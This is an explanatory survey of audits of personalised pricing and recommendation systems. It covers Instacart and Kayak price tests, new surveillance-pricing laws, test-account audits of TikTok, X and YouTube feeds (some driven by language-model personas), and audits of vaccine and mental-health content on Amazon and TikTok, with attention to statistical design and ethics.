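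Hannák's group had used control accounts to audit Google, and in 2014 it applied the method to shopping sites. According to Geoghegan and colleagues, that study recruited 300 real users and found that nine of 16 retail and travel sites either changed prices between customers or steered some of them towards more expensive products. Steering is different from changing prices, and a test with a fixed basket cannot detect it. It is also easy to misreport. The travel site Orbitz showed Mac users more expensive hotels, but EPIC testified that it charged them more.

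Karan, Balepur and Sundaram, in *Your Browsing History May Cost You* (2023), came closest to the design needed to answer the Instacart question. They sent identical searches at the same moment to Kayak, a flight and hotel price comparison site, from automated browsers with nine different profiles, including a control with no browsing history. They ran 112 flight searches a day for 58 days and 50 hotel searches for 116 days, and made more than 15 million price comparisons.

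The repetition showed that prices differed by chance by $0.44 for a flight and $0.09 for a hotel. By comparison, some profiles could expect to pay as much as $6.00 more for a flight, or $3.00 more for a hotel, than the profile with the lowest expected price. Many sellers, but not all, changed prices with browsing history. The control profile got the lowest flight prices on average, but some profiles with a history got lower hotel prices, so a clean browser does not guarantee a lower price.

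The main difficulty for Karan and colleagues was what they call "consensus", meaning that the auditor and the seller have to agree on what distinguishes two customers. If researchers build a "wealthy" profile and see no price difference, the seller may ignore wealth or may not have recognised the profile as wealthy. They avoided this problem by defining a profile only as a list of websites visited. Their result therefore shows that browsing history changed prices, but not what sellers inferred from it.

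Kayak suited the auditors partly because people can buy there without an account. On Instacart they would have to build the histories inside accounts. They could create 40 accounts with the same store, device and kind of address, and randomly assign 20 to build a history of buying premium brands at full price and the other 20 a history of buying discounted and own-label goods. All 40 would then fill the same basket at the same minute, every day for a month. Random price tests would affect both groups equally, apart from chance, so a lasting price gap between the groups would have to come from their histories.

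The draw has to apply to many accounts, because Instacart may keep a customer in the same price group for weeks. If each history had only one account and one of those accounts landed in an expensive group, its history would appear to have raised the price, and repeating the test for a month would make that mistake look more certain. By the formula above, if Instacart reshuffles its groups every day, 20 accounts per history over 30 days supply 600 independent observations per history, and the smallest detectable gap falls from 2.7% to about 0.5%. If the groups never change, the 30 days count as one and the threshold stays at 2.7%, so the auditors need more accounts to detect a smaller gap.

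They would also need a sign that Instacart had registered the histories. If the two halves get different product recommendations but the same prices, the null result is informative, because Instacart evidently distinguished between them but did not price accordingly. If the recommendations are also identical, the histories may have been too sparse. Building fuller ones means buying groceries for 40 accounts, which is a large part of why such a test costs much more than an afternoon of screenshots.

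### Instacart's withdrawal

The study came out on 9 December 2025. On 17 December Reuters reported that the FTC was investigating Instacart's pricing technology, and on 22 December the company ended all item price tests, which it had offered retailers since 2023. According to the Associated Press article *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), Instacart said the tests were neither dynamic nor surveillance pricing, but would not say how many customers they had affected.

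Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reported that retailers and brands may still test promotions and discounts after the price tests ended. Instacart says brands may use behavioural data for these offers. Not every tested price had been set by a retailer. Target told the researchers that it had no business relationship with Instacart, and Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge, the size of which it had been testing.

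### Disclosure laws and bans

New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires most companies that use personal data to set prices to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Shoppers can learn from this notice that their data was used to set a price, which they cannot learn by comparing screenshots. *The Washington Post* had to tell readers that it used their data to set subscription prices, as Geoghegan and colleagues note, and now faces a class action. But companies need not disclose which data they used or whether the data raised the price. In January 2026 the state's attorney general wrote to Instacart with concerns about its compliance, objecting that customers could reach its disclosure page only through fine print.

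Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey then passed outright bans on surveillance pricing in 2026. New Jersey's, which the governor signed in July, applies to groceries and covers data that shops collect through cameras and sensors as well as online, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). It also stops shops from installing new electronic shelf labels for a year (PYMNTS, *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*, 2026). Seattle's ban became law in October. On 12 November the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for a bill with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, observed that lawmakers were acting despite limited public evidence of the practice.

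New York State's legislature passed a broader bill in June. Godoy (2026), in *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*, reported that it would ban prices based on anything traceable to a person or device, such as browsing history, income or real-time location, but allow loyalty discounts and discounts for groups such as teachers. As of 19 November, Governor Kathy Hochul was still deciding whether to sign the bill. Clark (2026), in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*, described a six-figure campaign by the state's Business Council, which argues that the wording would stop companies from offering some discounts to particular customers. The attorney general's office, which helped write the bill, disputes this.

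Discounts are difficult for both legislators and auditors because a shop can show everyone the same list price and still charge them different amounts based on what it knows about them. EPIC gave the Maryland legislature the example of a shop that raises the list price of a $5 box of cereal to $9 and then offers each customer a personal "discount". EPIC wanted Maryland to remove its bill's exemption for discounts and loyalty offers, and to protect only those with published rules that anyone can check, such as student discounts.

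Federal policy relies mostly on disclosure. In August 2026 the FTC proposed to treat personalised pricing without a clear notice as potentially deceptive or unfair, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). The FTC acknowledges in the proposal that Congress has not given it the power to ban the practice in all circumstances, according to InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone*.

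The FTC can demand the evidence that the shoppers lacked. In October it ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Target, Walmart and Uber, to document the inputs, tools and procedures behind their prices. James (2026) reported in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that each company has 45 days to respond and that the agency can ask a federal court to compel an answer. The FTC has not said when it will publish its findings.

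## Feeds on X: test accounts run by language models

The Instacart volunteers could all fill the same basket, but social feeds have no equivalent because each one depends on the account's own history. Auditors who want to compare feeds have to create a history for each account and check that the platform has registered it, which takes up much of their work.

### Building an account, step by step

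Yan and Wu (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, asked whether TikTok shows left-leaning and right-leaning Americans different comments under the same video. They opened 25 accounts that posed as users aged 22 to 25. They meant to train ten to look left-leaning and ten to look right-leaning, and kept the other five without any history as controls.

In a pilot, accounts that only watched partisan videos did not get noticeably political feeds. Yan and Wu therefore made each account search for five prominent channels on its own side, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watch ten videos from each, on three days. To check that TikTok had detected each account's leaning, they fetched about 60 recommendations per account and labelled them by hand, without playing them, because that would have added to the account's history. An account passed if more than 35% of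 its recommendations were political and more of them favoured its own side than the other. Seventeen of the 20 accounts passed, four of them only after extra training. On average, 45% of the videos recommended to left-leaning accounts were left-leaning and 5% were right-leaning, while 41% of those recommended to right-leaning accounts were right-leaning and 6% were left-leaning.

The 17 accounts and the five controls then opened the same 65 videos about the 2024 US election, all from politically neutral channels, and a script saved the first 50 comments in order. Accounts on the same side serve as each other's controls. Yan and Wu ranked all pairs of accounts from most to least alike and calculated

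R = (average rank of opposite-side pairs − average rank of same-side pairs) / (N(N − 1)/4)

where N is the number of accounts. Two accounts per side make six pairs. If the two same-side pairs are the most alike, they take ranks 1 and 2 and the other four take ranks 3 to 6, so R = (4.5 − 1.5)/3 = 1, the maximum. If politics makes no difference, R is about 0.

All the accounts saw nearly the same comments, but for more than a quarter of the videos, R for the order of the comments was above 0.25. It is less clear whether TikTok moved comments that matched an account's political leaning higher up. Only five of the videos with strongly reordered comments had enough comments from both sides to test this, and the evidence from those five was mixed, though somewhat more consistent for right-leaning accounts.

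An auditor has to decide whom to imitate before doing any of this, which is why *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok advertising to minors, puts the audit question first. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) took its question from families in Kyrgyzstan who feared that YouTube was teaching their children Russian. The researchers watched how children there found videos and designed accounts that searched and browsed the same way. Research assistants in Bishkek labelled the languages in 10,741 videos. An account that had watched a run of Kyrgyz cartoons was likely to get fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than a new account. An auditor using an off-the-shelf American profile would not have looked for this result.

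### Scripts, and copies of a history

These accounts all follow scripts, such as "watch anything about cooking to the end and skip the rest". Scripts make an account's behaviour easy to repeat and allow some clean experiments. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained TikTok accounts on cooking, fitness or sports betting. After confirming that TikTok treated copied accounts alike, they copied each account's viewing history into several new accounts. For the next 200 videos, some copies skipped everything on the topic and others marked it "Not Interested". Both reduced how often the topic appeared, and "Not Interested" usually reduced it more. When some copies started watching the topic again, it came to dominate many of their feeds, though less often for sports betting.

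The copies had the same history, so any difference between them beyond chance came from what they did next. Copying partly solves the problem that an outsider cannot replay a user's history with one detail changed. But Kaplan and colleagues could replay only a 200-video history that their own script had generated.

Scripts also need a way to recognise relevant videos, which earlier audits did by matching hashtags. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, instead used a language model to judge from each video's description and audio transcript whether it matched the account's topic and stance. Following a fixed rule, the account watched, liked and bookmarked matching videos and skipped the rest. On 350 hand-labelled videos, the model got the topic right at least 95% of the time and the stance at least 90%.

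Pecher and colleagues trained eight accounts on each of four divisive topics and also had them engage with any cooking videos that appeared. Over 15 days, the US politics accounts received 5,117 videos on their topic, the flat-earth accounts 735, the vaccination accounts 126 and the climate accounts six. Cooking videos took over the feeds of the last three groups. TikTok may play down topics prone to misinformation, or it may have fewer videos on them to show, although the leading vaccine hashtags were about as popular as the political ones. The same model chose which videos the accounts engaged with and counted the videos on each topic, which is a weakness. If the model fails to recognise a kind of climate video, the account does not engage with such videos, TikTok shows fewer of them, and the count misses the ones it does show.

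### Fourteen personas on X

Morosini and colleagues went further and let a language model choose every action. Their accounts ran on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. Each account followed one of 14 personas, written descriptions that determine how the account behaves. The researchers drew each persona's age, gender, race, education and city from US census figures, weighting age by how much each age group uses X. They drew its politics from a typology that sorts Americans into nine types, such as "Populist Right" and "Progressive Left", developed by the polling organisation Pew Research Center. Six personas leaned right and eight left.

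The model first picked accounts to follow from X's suggestions. Each account was then to browse eight times a day for about ten minutes, with the time split equally between the algorithmic For You feed and the chronological Following feed. For every post, the software sent GPT-4o the persona and the post's text, author and like count. The model then chose to like the post, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it. The prompt instructed the model to choose something other than "ignore" for at least one in five posts.

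The researchers planned 80 accounts for each persona, divided at random into four groups of 20. One group was the baseline. In each of the others, they changed one attribute visible to X: the birth date given at registration, the display name (a man's or a woman's), or the state from which the account appeared to connect. The prompt stayed the same, so an account registered with an age of 70 might still behave like a 35-year-old.

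That makes 14 × 80 = 1,120 accounts, the number in the paper's abstract. According to an appendix, 294 of them failed X's checks at sign-up. The other 826 logged 243,259 decisions about posts.

### The same behaviour with a different signal

The design exists to estimate Δ, the effect on a feature of the feed, Y, of changing a signal, s, while the way of behaving, π, stays the same. An ordinary audit compares two kinds of user who differ in both, and estimates E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀]. Adding and subtracting the same middle term splits that gap in two:

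gap = (E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₁]) + (E[Y | s₀, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀])

The first bracket is Δ, the effect of the signal, and the second is the effect of behaviour. In the earlier example of displayed age, these were 3 and 15 points.

A study of real people can measure only the combined effect of a user's characteristics and behaviour on the feed. Scripted audits often have the same problem because auditors choose to vary several of these at once. An auditor who wants an "older conservative" typically gives the account both an early birth date and conservative viewing habits, and then cannot tell which of them changed the feed.

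Holding π fixed means using the same prompt, but the accounts' actions can still differ. Suppose X shows slightly more politics to accounts with an earlier birth date. The persona then has more political posts to react to, and its reactions may bring still more politics the next day. Δ includes both the initial difference and this feedback. It describes what a user with that birth date would experience over the period, and it can be much larger than the ranking system's response to age at any one moment.

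### What the For You feed added

The researchers had a second language model label each post as political or not, left or right, and polarising or not, and used a standard classifier for toxicity. For each type of post, they compared its share in the two feeds:

amplification = (share in For You / share in Following − 1) × 100%

| Type of post | Following | For You | Amplification | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
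|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14% | +18% | +9% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23% | +22% | +25% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6% (could be chance) | −1% (could be chance) | −17% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32% | +37% | +26% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39% | +80% | −4% (could be chance) |

The For You shares are calculated from the published baselines and percentages. Toxic posts had the largest relative increase, but this amounted to 1.5 extra posts per hundred, compared with more than five for political posts.

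X amplified right-leaning posts about equally for left-leaning and right-leaning personas. This may matter a great deal for an election, but it is not personalisation. X also demoted left-leaning posts for right-leaning personas and showed more toxic material to left-leaning personas, and these differences look more like personalisation.

Comparing For You with Following measures the whole difference between the two feeds, including the posts For You adds from accounts the user doesn't follow. The chronological Following feed is not a neutral baseline, because the test accounts chose whom to follow from a list that X suggested. Although most personas leaned left, their Following feeds held more than twice as many right-leaning posts as left-leaning ones. Users who built up their follows over ten years would have a different baseline.

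*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) analysed the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 real American Twitter users, collected at the same moments in February 2023. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the algorithm than left-leaning ones, whatever the user's own party. In a politically balanced subset of 376 users, Elon Musk's posts appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 algorithmic ones. The advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared after controls for verification, how agitating an account's posts were, and whether Musk had replied to it or shared its posts. This suggests that the algorithm favoured a posting style and connections that were more common on the right. Morosini and colleagues' audit cannot test that explanation, because it varied who read the posts rather than who wrote them.

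### Age, gender and location

Morosini and colleagues used a simpler outcome for the three changed signals, the share of a type of post in For You minus its share in Following for each account on each day. Three signals and six outcomes (the five in the table, plus posts by authors with many followers) give 18 average effects. Two were significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one. An older birth date raised this difference by 0.8 points for toxic posts, and a more urban state lowered it by 1.6 points for polarising posts. Neither effect was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

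A null result like this excludes only large effects. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of gender on political posts runs from −1.5 to +3.3 points, and the For You feed added a little over 5 points of political posts in total. Karan and colleagues' "consensus" problem on Kayak also applies here. X knew the declared birth dates, but it may never have inferred a gender from the display names. Without that inference, the accounts did not test its response to gender.

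The averages may also hide effects that cancel out, if an older birth date brings more toxic posts to one persona and fewer to another. Estimating each effect separately for every persona gives 252 estimates, of which 26 were significant, about twice the 13 expected by chance. For each of the six outcomes, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. Morosini and colleagues rightly call this analysis exploratory, because each estimate compares about 15 surviving accounts with about 15 others. A second run with fresh accounts would resolve much of the doubt, since real effects should reappear with the same sign for the same persona.

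### Accounts, not posts

The study's effective sample size is smaller than its 243,259 logged decisions, because posts in one account's feed resemble each other. An account that happens to open the replies to two political posts on its first day may get a more political feed for the rest of the month, so its later posts would reflect that one chance event.

The standard correction divides the number of posts by a factor that grows with the number per account:

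effective sample = posts / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of posts per account, about 295 in this case, and ρ is the correlation between two posts in the same feed. As an illustration, if ρ is only 0.05, the factor is 1 + 294 × 0.05 = 15.7. The 243,259 posts then carry about as much information as 15,500 independent ones, and the margin of error is about four times as wide as it would be if every post were independent.

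Doubling the posts per account would raise the effective sample only from about 15,500 to 16,000, and no amount of scrolling could raise it above 826/0.05 = 16,520. Doubling the number of accounts would double the effective sample. The researchers also randomised accounts rather than posts, so X's response to a birth date is an effect on the whole account. For these reasons, Morosini and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of their age, gender and location effects by account.

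The left and right columns of the table have the same problem at the level of personas. About 59 accounts share each persona and react to posts in nearly the same way, so the researchers calculated uncertainty by persona. The comparison between camps therefore rests on eight personas against six, and methods for estimating uncertainty from so few groups tend to give intervals that are too narrow. Adding more accounts with the same 14 personas cannot show how X would treat a different persona.

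### Do the model's users resemble people?

The accounts opened the replies to 57% of posts, ignored 37%, liked 6% and followed 13 authors in total. They reacted to three times as many posts as the prompt required. On an average day an account handled about 25 posts, or roughly three per session if all eight sessions ran. The model judged each post without access to the previous one, so repetition could not make it less likely to engage.

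Language models simulating users are known to act more often than people do. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes a prompt reminding the simulated user that "humans typically take a very limited number of actions". The personas were also unusually political. None belonged to Pew's "Stressed Sideliners", the 15% of American adults who are largely disengaged from politics.

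Morosini and colleagues reply that the model need not imitate people well, as long as it behaves the same way in every copy and realistically enough to trigger personalisation. They argue that any bias it adds to all the copies cancels out when one group is subtracted from another. This holds if the bias shifts every group's feed by the same amount. But if X's response to a signal depends on how the account behaves, as their own results for individual personas suggest, X may respond differently to the birth date of an account that opens the replies to most of its posts than to a person's. The subtraction would then still be valid, but only for users who behave like GPT-4o.

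Two kinds of check could narrow this gap. The first is to compare a model with real users. *BluePrint* (2025), a dataset of real social media users, is used to score a model on whether it predicts which posts they liked, reposted or ignored, and to test whether people can tell its posts from human ones. The second is to see whether simulated users respond to a change as people do. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of model users on simulated X feeds and added news posts to some of the feeds. News rose from 1.1% of the users' actions to 7.6% with two added posts in a feed of 40, and to 12% with four. The direction matched an earlier field study of real people, though that study measured watching news rather than reacting to it. Moving the two posts to the top of the feed raised the figure to 41%.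 No human study supports that figure, and because the model read all 40 posts at once, it may reflect how language models read long texts more than how people scroll.

### Accounts that fail

Excluding accounts from an audit can change its result. Yan and Wu dropped the three accounts that TikTok had not recognised as partisan. If the other 17 showed a reordering effect of 0.20 and the three would have shown none, the published effect would be 0.20, but the average over all 20 accounts would be 17 × 0.20 / 20 = 0.17. The first figure estimates what TikTok does once it has recognised a user's politics, and the second estimates what happens to everyone who behaves in a partisan way. An audit should report both, because the gap grows as more accounts go unrecognised. If half had failed, the second figure would be 0.10.

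Excluding simulated users does more harm when the treatment affects which ones are excluded. Li and colleagues excluded those who never acted. If they began with about 3,000 users in each of five randomly assigned groups, this removed about 18% of the control group but only 4% to 6% of the other groups, because added news gave users more reason to act. The exclusion left a more active control group, so the study probably understates how much the added news raised engagement.

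The account losses on X look less harmful. Morosini and colleagues argue that accounts with the same persona and the same signals are interchangeable, so failures at sign-up make the study less precise without biasing it. Suspensions could also remove accounts later. The median account was active for 12 of the 24 days, and changing the age, gender or location made no detectable difference to how long accounts lasted.

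### Bots that inherit a real person's history

Researchers can base a test account on a real user. For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues used desktop browsing records from 87,988 Americans in a panel run by the audience-measurement firm Nielsen. They picked 125 viewing histories and deliberately over-represented heavy viewers of far-right channels, who are too rare to appear often in a survey.

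For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three chose from YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random sidebar video and one took a random homepage video. The team ran most histories more than once, since YouTube's recommendations vary even between identical accounts.

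On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that followed the person. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist viewer's videos. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right videos after about 30 of these, but the homepage still showed a few after 90.

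Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences drive partisan viewing and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that someone who let YouTube choose every video would see less partisan videos than these viewers watched. The viewers' records already reflect YouTube's influence, because some of the 60 videos they went on to watch were presumably recommendations they had clicked.

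The method also has practical limits. It leaves out phones, and the bots watched at double speed to fit months of viewing into days. It cannot vary age or gender while holding behaviour fixed, unless someone adds Morosini and colleagues' random signals to the borrowed histories. None of these studies did this, but it would combine realistic behaviour with control over the data the platform receives.

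### How long a finding lasts

YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce what it called borderline content, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that nobody outside the company can now test the old version. X has also rewritten its system since the 2024 audit. Right-leaning accounts were amplified in both the real feeds of February 2023 and the test feeds of November 2024, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to one version of the system. There is no second measurement to support the age, gender and location results.

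Such results can change quickly. When *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reran earlier experiments in early 2025, the hashtags in two identical accounts' feeds overlapped by 10%, compared with 35% in the original study more than three years before. Watching a video for longer now changed the feed more than following its creator, the reverse of the original ranking. The researchers then requested the accounts' data under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and found that for most accounts TikTok's records included viewing but not likes or follows. Records for ordinary people who used only the website had the same gap. Some of the apparent change may therefore come from actions that TikTok never recorded, which is a good reason to make such a request in every audit.

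Repeating an audit faithfully may not reveal what changed. According to Pecher and colleagues, earlier audits found that TikTok leaned towards right-wing videos around the 2024 election. In January 2026 they trained four accounts equally on both sides of US politics, and TikTok recommended mostly videos opposed to the right. The algorithm may have changed, or creators may have been posting more such videos. An audit that saves every recommended video, not only the totals, at least lets later researchers check which videos the accounts were shown.

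### Fake accounts among real people

Platforms' terms usually forbid such accounts, and Morosini and colleagues relied on a 2018 US court decision and a law clinic's advice that their research was lawful. Even lawful test accounts may affect other users. The X accounts wrote no posts, but they liked 14,095 in the weeks after a presidential election. An extra like makes little difference to a post that already has 10,000, but it might carry a post with three into more feeds, and it falsely signals to the author that a person approved.

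Yan and Wu let their accounts only search and watch, and deleted them afterwards. The limited activity weakened the signal, and they say their estimate of personalisation is probably too low as a result. Pecher and colleagues had their accounts like and bookmark videos, but kept the number of accounts small. They had approval from an ethics committee and held workshops with ethics and legal experts that identified 36 possible risks. Morosini and colleagues' ethics board exempted their study, but they accept that accounts able to post and reply would need much closer review. Accounts that argue with strangers could change what those people believe about public opinion without their consent.

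The people whose posts the accounts collect have not consented either. A record of who posted what about an election reveals political opinions, which EU law protects as a special category of data. Pecher and colleagues left creators' names out of their dataset. Morosini and colleagues recorded each author's handle, partly because they needed follower counts. Auditors could usually replace handles with codes after collecting those counts.

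Platforms also have good reasons to remove fake accounts, since propaganda campaigns use them too. The reproduction study on TikTok lost five accounts during the audit and 15 more afterwards, and bans came so quickly in Italy that the researchers had to give up there. They want platforms to exempt legitimate research. With an exemption, auditors would not have to hide, which is the hardest part of the method to defend. But the company would also know which accounts belong to auditors, and could show them a better feed than other users get.

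## Health information on Amazon and TikTok: audits with expert labels

Researchers auditing health information have to decide which claims are misleading or harmful before they can count them, whereas those auditing political posts can count how many lean left or right without deciding who is correct. Where researchers draw the line on health claims can change the result severalfold.

### Vaccine searches on Amazon

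Juneja and Mitra (2021), in *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, ran what they believe was the first large audit of an online shop for vaccine misinformation. To find search terms that people use, they started from two Google Trends topics, "vaccine" and "vaccine controversies", and followed the related topics listed there. They then took popular queries from Trends and from Amazon's search suggestions, ending up with 48 queries on ten topics, ranging from "flu shot" to "anti vaccine shirt".

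In May 2020, automated browsers with no account or history ran every query once a day for 15 days in each of Amazon's five sort orders. The top ten results came to 36,000 listings of 3,180 different products. Of these, 10.47% promoted health misinformation, 8.99% debunked it and 40.81% were neutral. The other 40% were unrelated to health, in a foreign language, no longer on sale or impossible to judge. Excluding those, the share promoting misinformation was 17%.

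The 10.47% appears to count each product once, however often Amazon showed it. Counting repeats makes a large difference for the recommendations on product pages. Of 1,853 different recommended products, 240 (12.95%) promoted misinformation. Juneja and Mitra also scored each of the 16,815 recommendations as 1 if it promoted misinformation, −1 if it debunked it and 0 otherwise, and the average was 0.417. That average is the promoting share minus the debunking share, so at least 41.7% of all recommendations promoted misinformation. This is a better measure of exposure, though only for someone who opens the top results for these 48 queries, some of which ask for anti-vaccine products.

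The researchers measured the effect of ranking separately. Suppose three results score 1, 0 and −1, in that order. Their plain average is 0. The averages of the top one, the top two and all three are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the mean of those averages is 0.5, which comes entirely from the order. Ranking favoured misleading products on six of the ten topics in Amazon's default order, and on eight when the browsers sorted by customer rating or from the lowest price. Only the "newest arrivals" order leaned towards debunking.

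### Which actions changed the recommendations

The browsers had no history, so none of this was personalisation. To test for personalisation, Juneja and Mitra ran 40 accounts for a week in August 2020. Thirty-six of them built a history by repeating one of six actions: searching for a book, clicking on it, adding it to the cart, marking a positive review as helpful, following an author, or searching for the book on Google. Each account used only one kind of book (misleading, neutral or debunking), and two accounts performed each combination of action and kind. The other four were two controls and their duplicates.

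In the default sort order, a control and its duplicate differed so much (Jaccard overlap below 0.8, Kendall's tau below 0.2) that the researchers could not tell whether history affected the results. In the other three sort orders they tested, history made no difference beyond the noise, and it had little or no effect on search suggestions.

Homepage recommendations changed only for accounts that had clicked on books. By the fourth day, the homepage products that the researchers analysed were all misleading for accounts that clicked on misleading books, while accounts that clicked on neutral books got only neutral products.

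Accounts that added the misleading books to their carts saw less misinformation than those that only clicked. Juneja and Mitra concluded that Amazon recommends such products most to people who have shown interest but no intention to buy. The evidence for this is thin because it compares two accounts with two others, and the statistical tests treated six accounts over seven days as 42 independent observations. Adding a book to the cart also brings up an extra block of recommendations, "Inspired by your shopping trends", which may explain the difference by diluting the other recommendations.

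Any recommender that offers more of what a customer clicked on would behave like this, whether the product was a vaccine book or anything else. Juneja and Mitra criticise Amazon for making no exception for health. Their accounts were also more uniform than any real customer's, since each saw only one kind of book for a week. Other systems may respond differently. In Pecher and colleagues' audit of TikTok, cooking videos displaced the vaccination videos.

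### Accounts that pose as 13-year-olds

Two campaigning organisations have tested what TikTok shows to teenagers interested in mental health. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Deadly by Design* (2022) used accounts with a stated age of 13, the youngest TikTok allows, and researchers scrolled the For You feed by hand. Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) combined a few such accounts with a larger automated test. Amnesty's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) repeated the work in France, where the EU's Digital Services Act requires TikTok to reduce risks to children.

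| Test | Accounts | How they signalled interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2022 | 8 in four countries, 30 minutes each | Watched for 10 seconds and liked | First suicide-related video after 2.6 minutes on the fastest account |
| Amnesty International, 2023, automated | 40 in Kenya and the US, about 10 hours each; TikTok disabled 9 | Rewatched videos whose descriptions held listed terms | Mental health videos peaked at 40–55% of US feeds |
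| Amnesty International, 2023, by hand | 3 in Kenya, the Philippines and the US, an hour each | Rewatched | 57–72% of the feed about mental health, starting after 3 to 20 minutes |
| Amnesty International, 2025, by hand | 3 in France, 3–4 hours each | Rewatched | All saw videos expressing suicidal thoughts within three hours, two of them within 45 minutes |
| Amnesty International, 2025, automated | 12 in France | Replayed one account's viewing history | Sad videos made up 4.9% of the history and almost 13% of the recommendations |

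The fastest time in a group is a poor measure because it tends to fall as researchers add accounts. It may also not reflect personalisation. TikTok showed all three French accounts sad videos in their first five minutes, before they had signalled any interest. The 2022 test had no accounts that scrolled without engaging, so it is unclear how many of its early videos TikTok would have shown to any new 13-year-old.

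The best-known figure from 2022 was that TikTok showed a video about mental health or body image every 39 seconds. It came from four accounts that received 185 such videos in two hours of scrolling. The count included every video about weight loss, even those with healthy advice. The researchers used the term "harmful content" only for videos about eating disorders, self-harm and suicide. The same accounts received 35 of those, or one every 206 seconds. Good Morning America's headline, *TikTok pushes harmful content to teens every 39 seconds, new report claims*, applied the narrower term to the broader count.

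The other four accounts had "loseweight" in their usernames and received 74 videos about self-harm and suicide, compared with six for the first four. The Center for Countering Digital Hate concluded that TikTok had identified vulnerable users and shown them more of these videos. But the "loseweight" accounts received only 17 videos about body image, compared with 87 for the others, the opposite of what we would expect if TikTok were using the usernames to choose videos. Some accounts could have been shown a few early videos about sadness by chance, liked them, and received different recommendations as a result. With only four accounts in each group and no duplicates, the test cannot show whether the usernames or chance caused the difference.

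### TikTok's replies and the test in France

TikTok disputed the 2022 findings. One objection to all these tests is that no teenager skips everything except sad videos. In 2023, Amnesty International ran a group of accounts that rewatched videos about pets, travel and other general interests as well as mental health. Mental health videos made up less than 1% of these accounts' feeds in the US and at most 1.4% in Kenya. The list of general terms was three times as long as the mental health list, so these accounts leaned heavily towards ordinary interests. Even so, the steep rise in the table describes users whose only visible interest is sadness. Some real users may come close to that when they are unwell. A 21-year-old student in Manila told Amnesty that about 80% of his feed concerned mental health when he felt low.

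Unlike real teenagers, Amnesty's accounts also never liked or commented on videos, searched, or followed other accounts. Amnesty therefore argues that its figures are likely to be too low.

TikTok told Amnesty in July 2023 that it bans videos promoting suicide and breaks up repetitive patterns, so that users don't see clusters of content "that may be fine if seen occasionally". Amnesty checked this by hand in 2025 and found no sign that anything interrupted the stream. When Amnesty asked in March 2025 what had changed, TikTok listed well-being measures, most of which had been in place during the first study. TikTok did not respond to the French findings before publication.

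For the automated test in France, the researchers downloaded the viewing history of one manually run account and replayed parts of it on new accounts, watching each video for as long as the original account had. They waited 30 minutes, then fetched 201 recommendations per account without watching any. When sad videos made up 7.6% of the history, they made up 16% of the recommendations. Self-harm videos had a weaker effect, but accounts with more of them in their history were still recommended more of them.

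Those ratios need careful interpretation because 4.9% understates how much sadness dominated the signal TikTok received. The original account had skipped other topics, so TikTok had little evidence of a rival interest. Each percentage also comes from only two accounts. TikTok's export of each copy's history was missing 10% to 15% of the replayed videos, so the researchers counted only those that TikTok had recorded.

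Such tests now matter to regulators. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a post for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) describes the European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. She concludes from the Commission's recent cases that platforms must now engage with independent research in their risk assessments.

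### Who decides what is misleading

For the Amazon audit, Juneja and Mitra drafted a labelling scheme from 200 products. Six researchers with experience of online misinformation then labelled 32 of them independently and revised the scheme until they agreed. A dietary supplement counted as misleading if its seller claimed, without approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, that it treated a disease. All medicines were marked as neutral because judging each one's claims was beyond the project, so the reported share of misleading products is a lower bound in that respect. The scheme was broad in other respects. For example, one of the "misleading" books used to build the accounts' histories was *Herbal Antibiotics*, which is not about vaccines.

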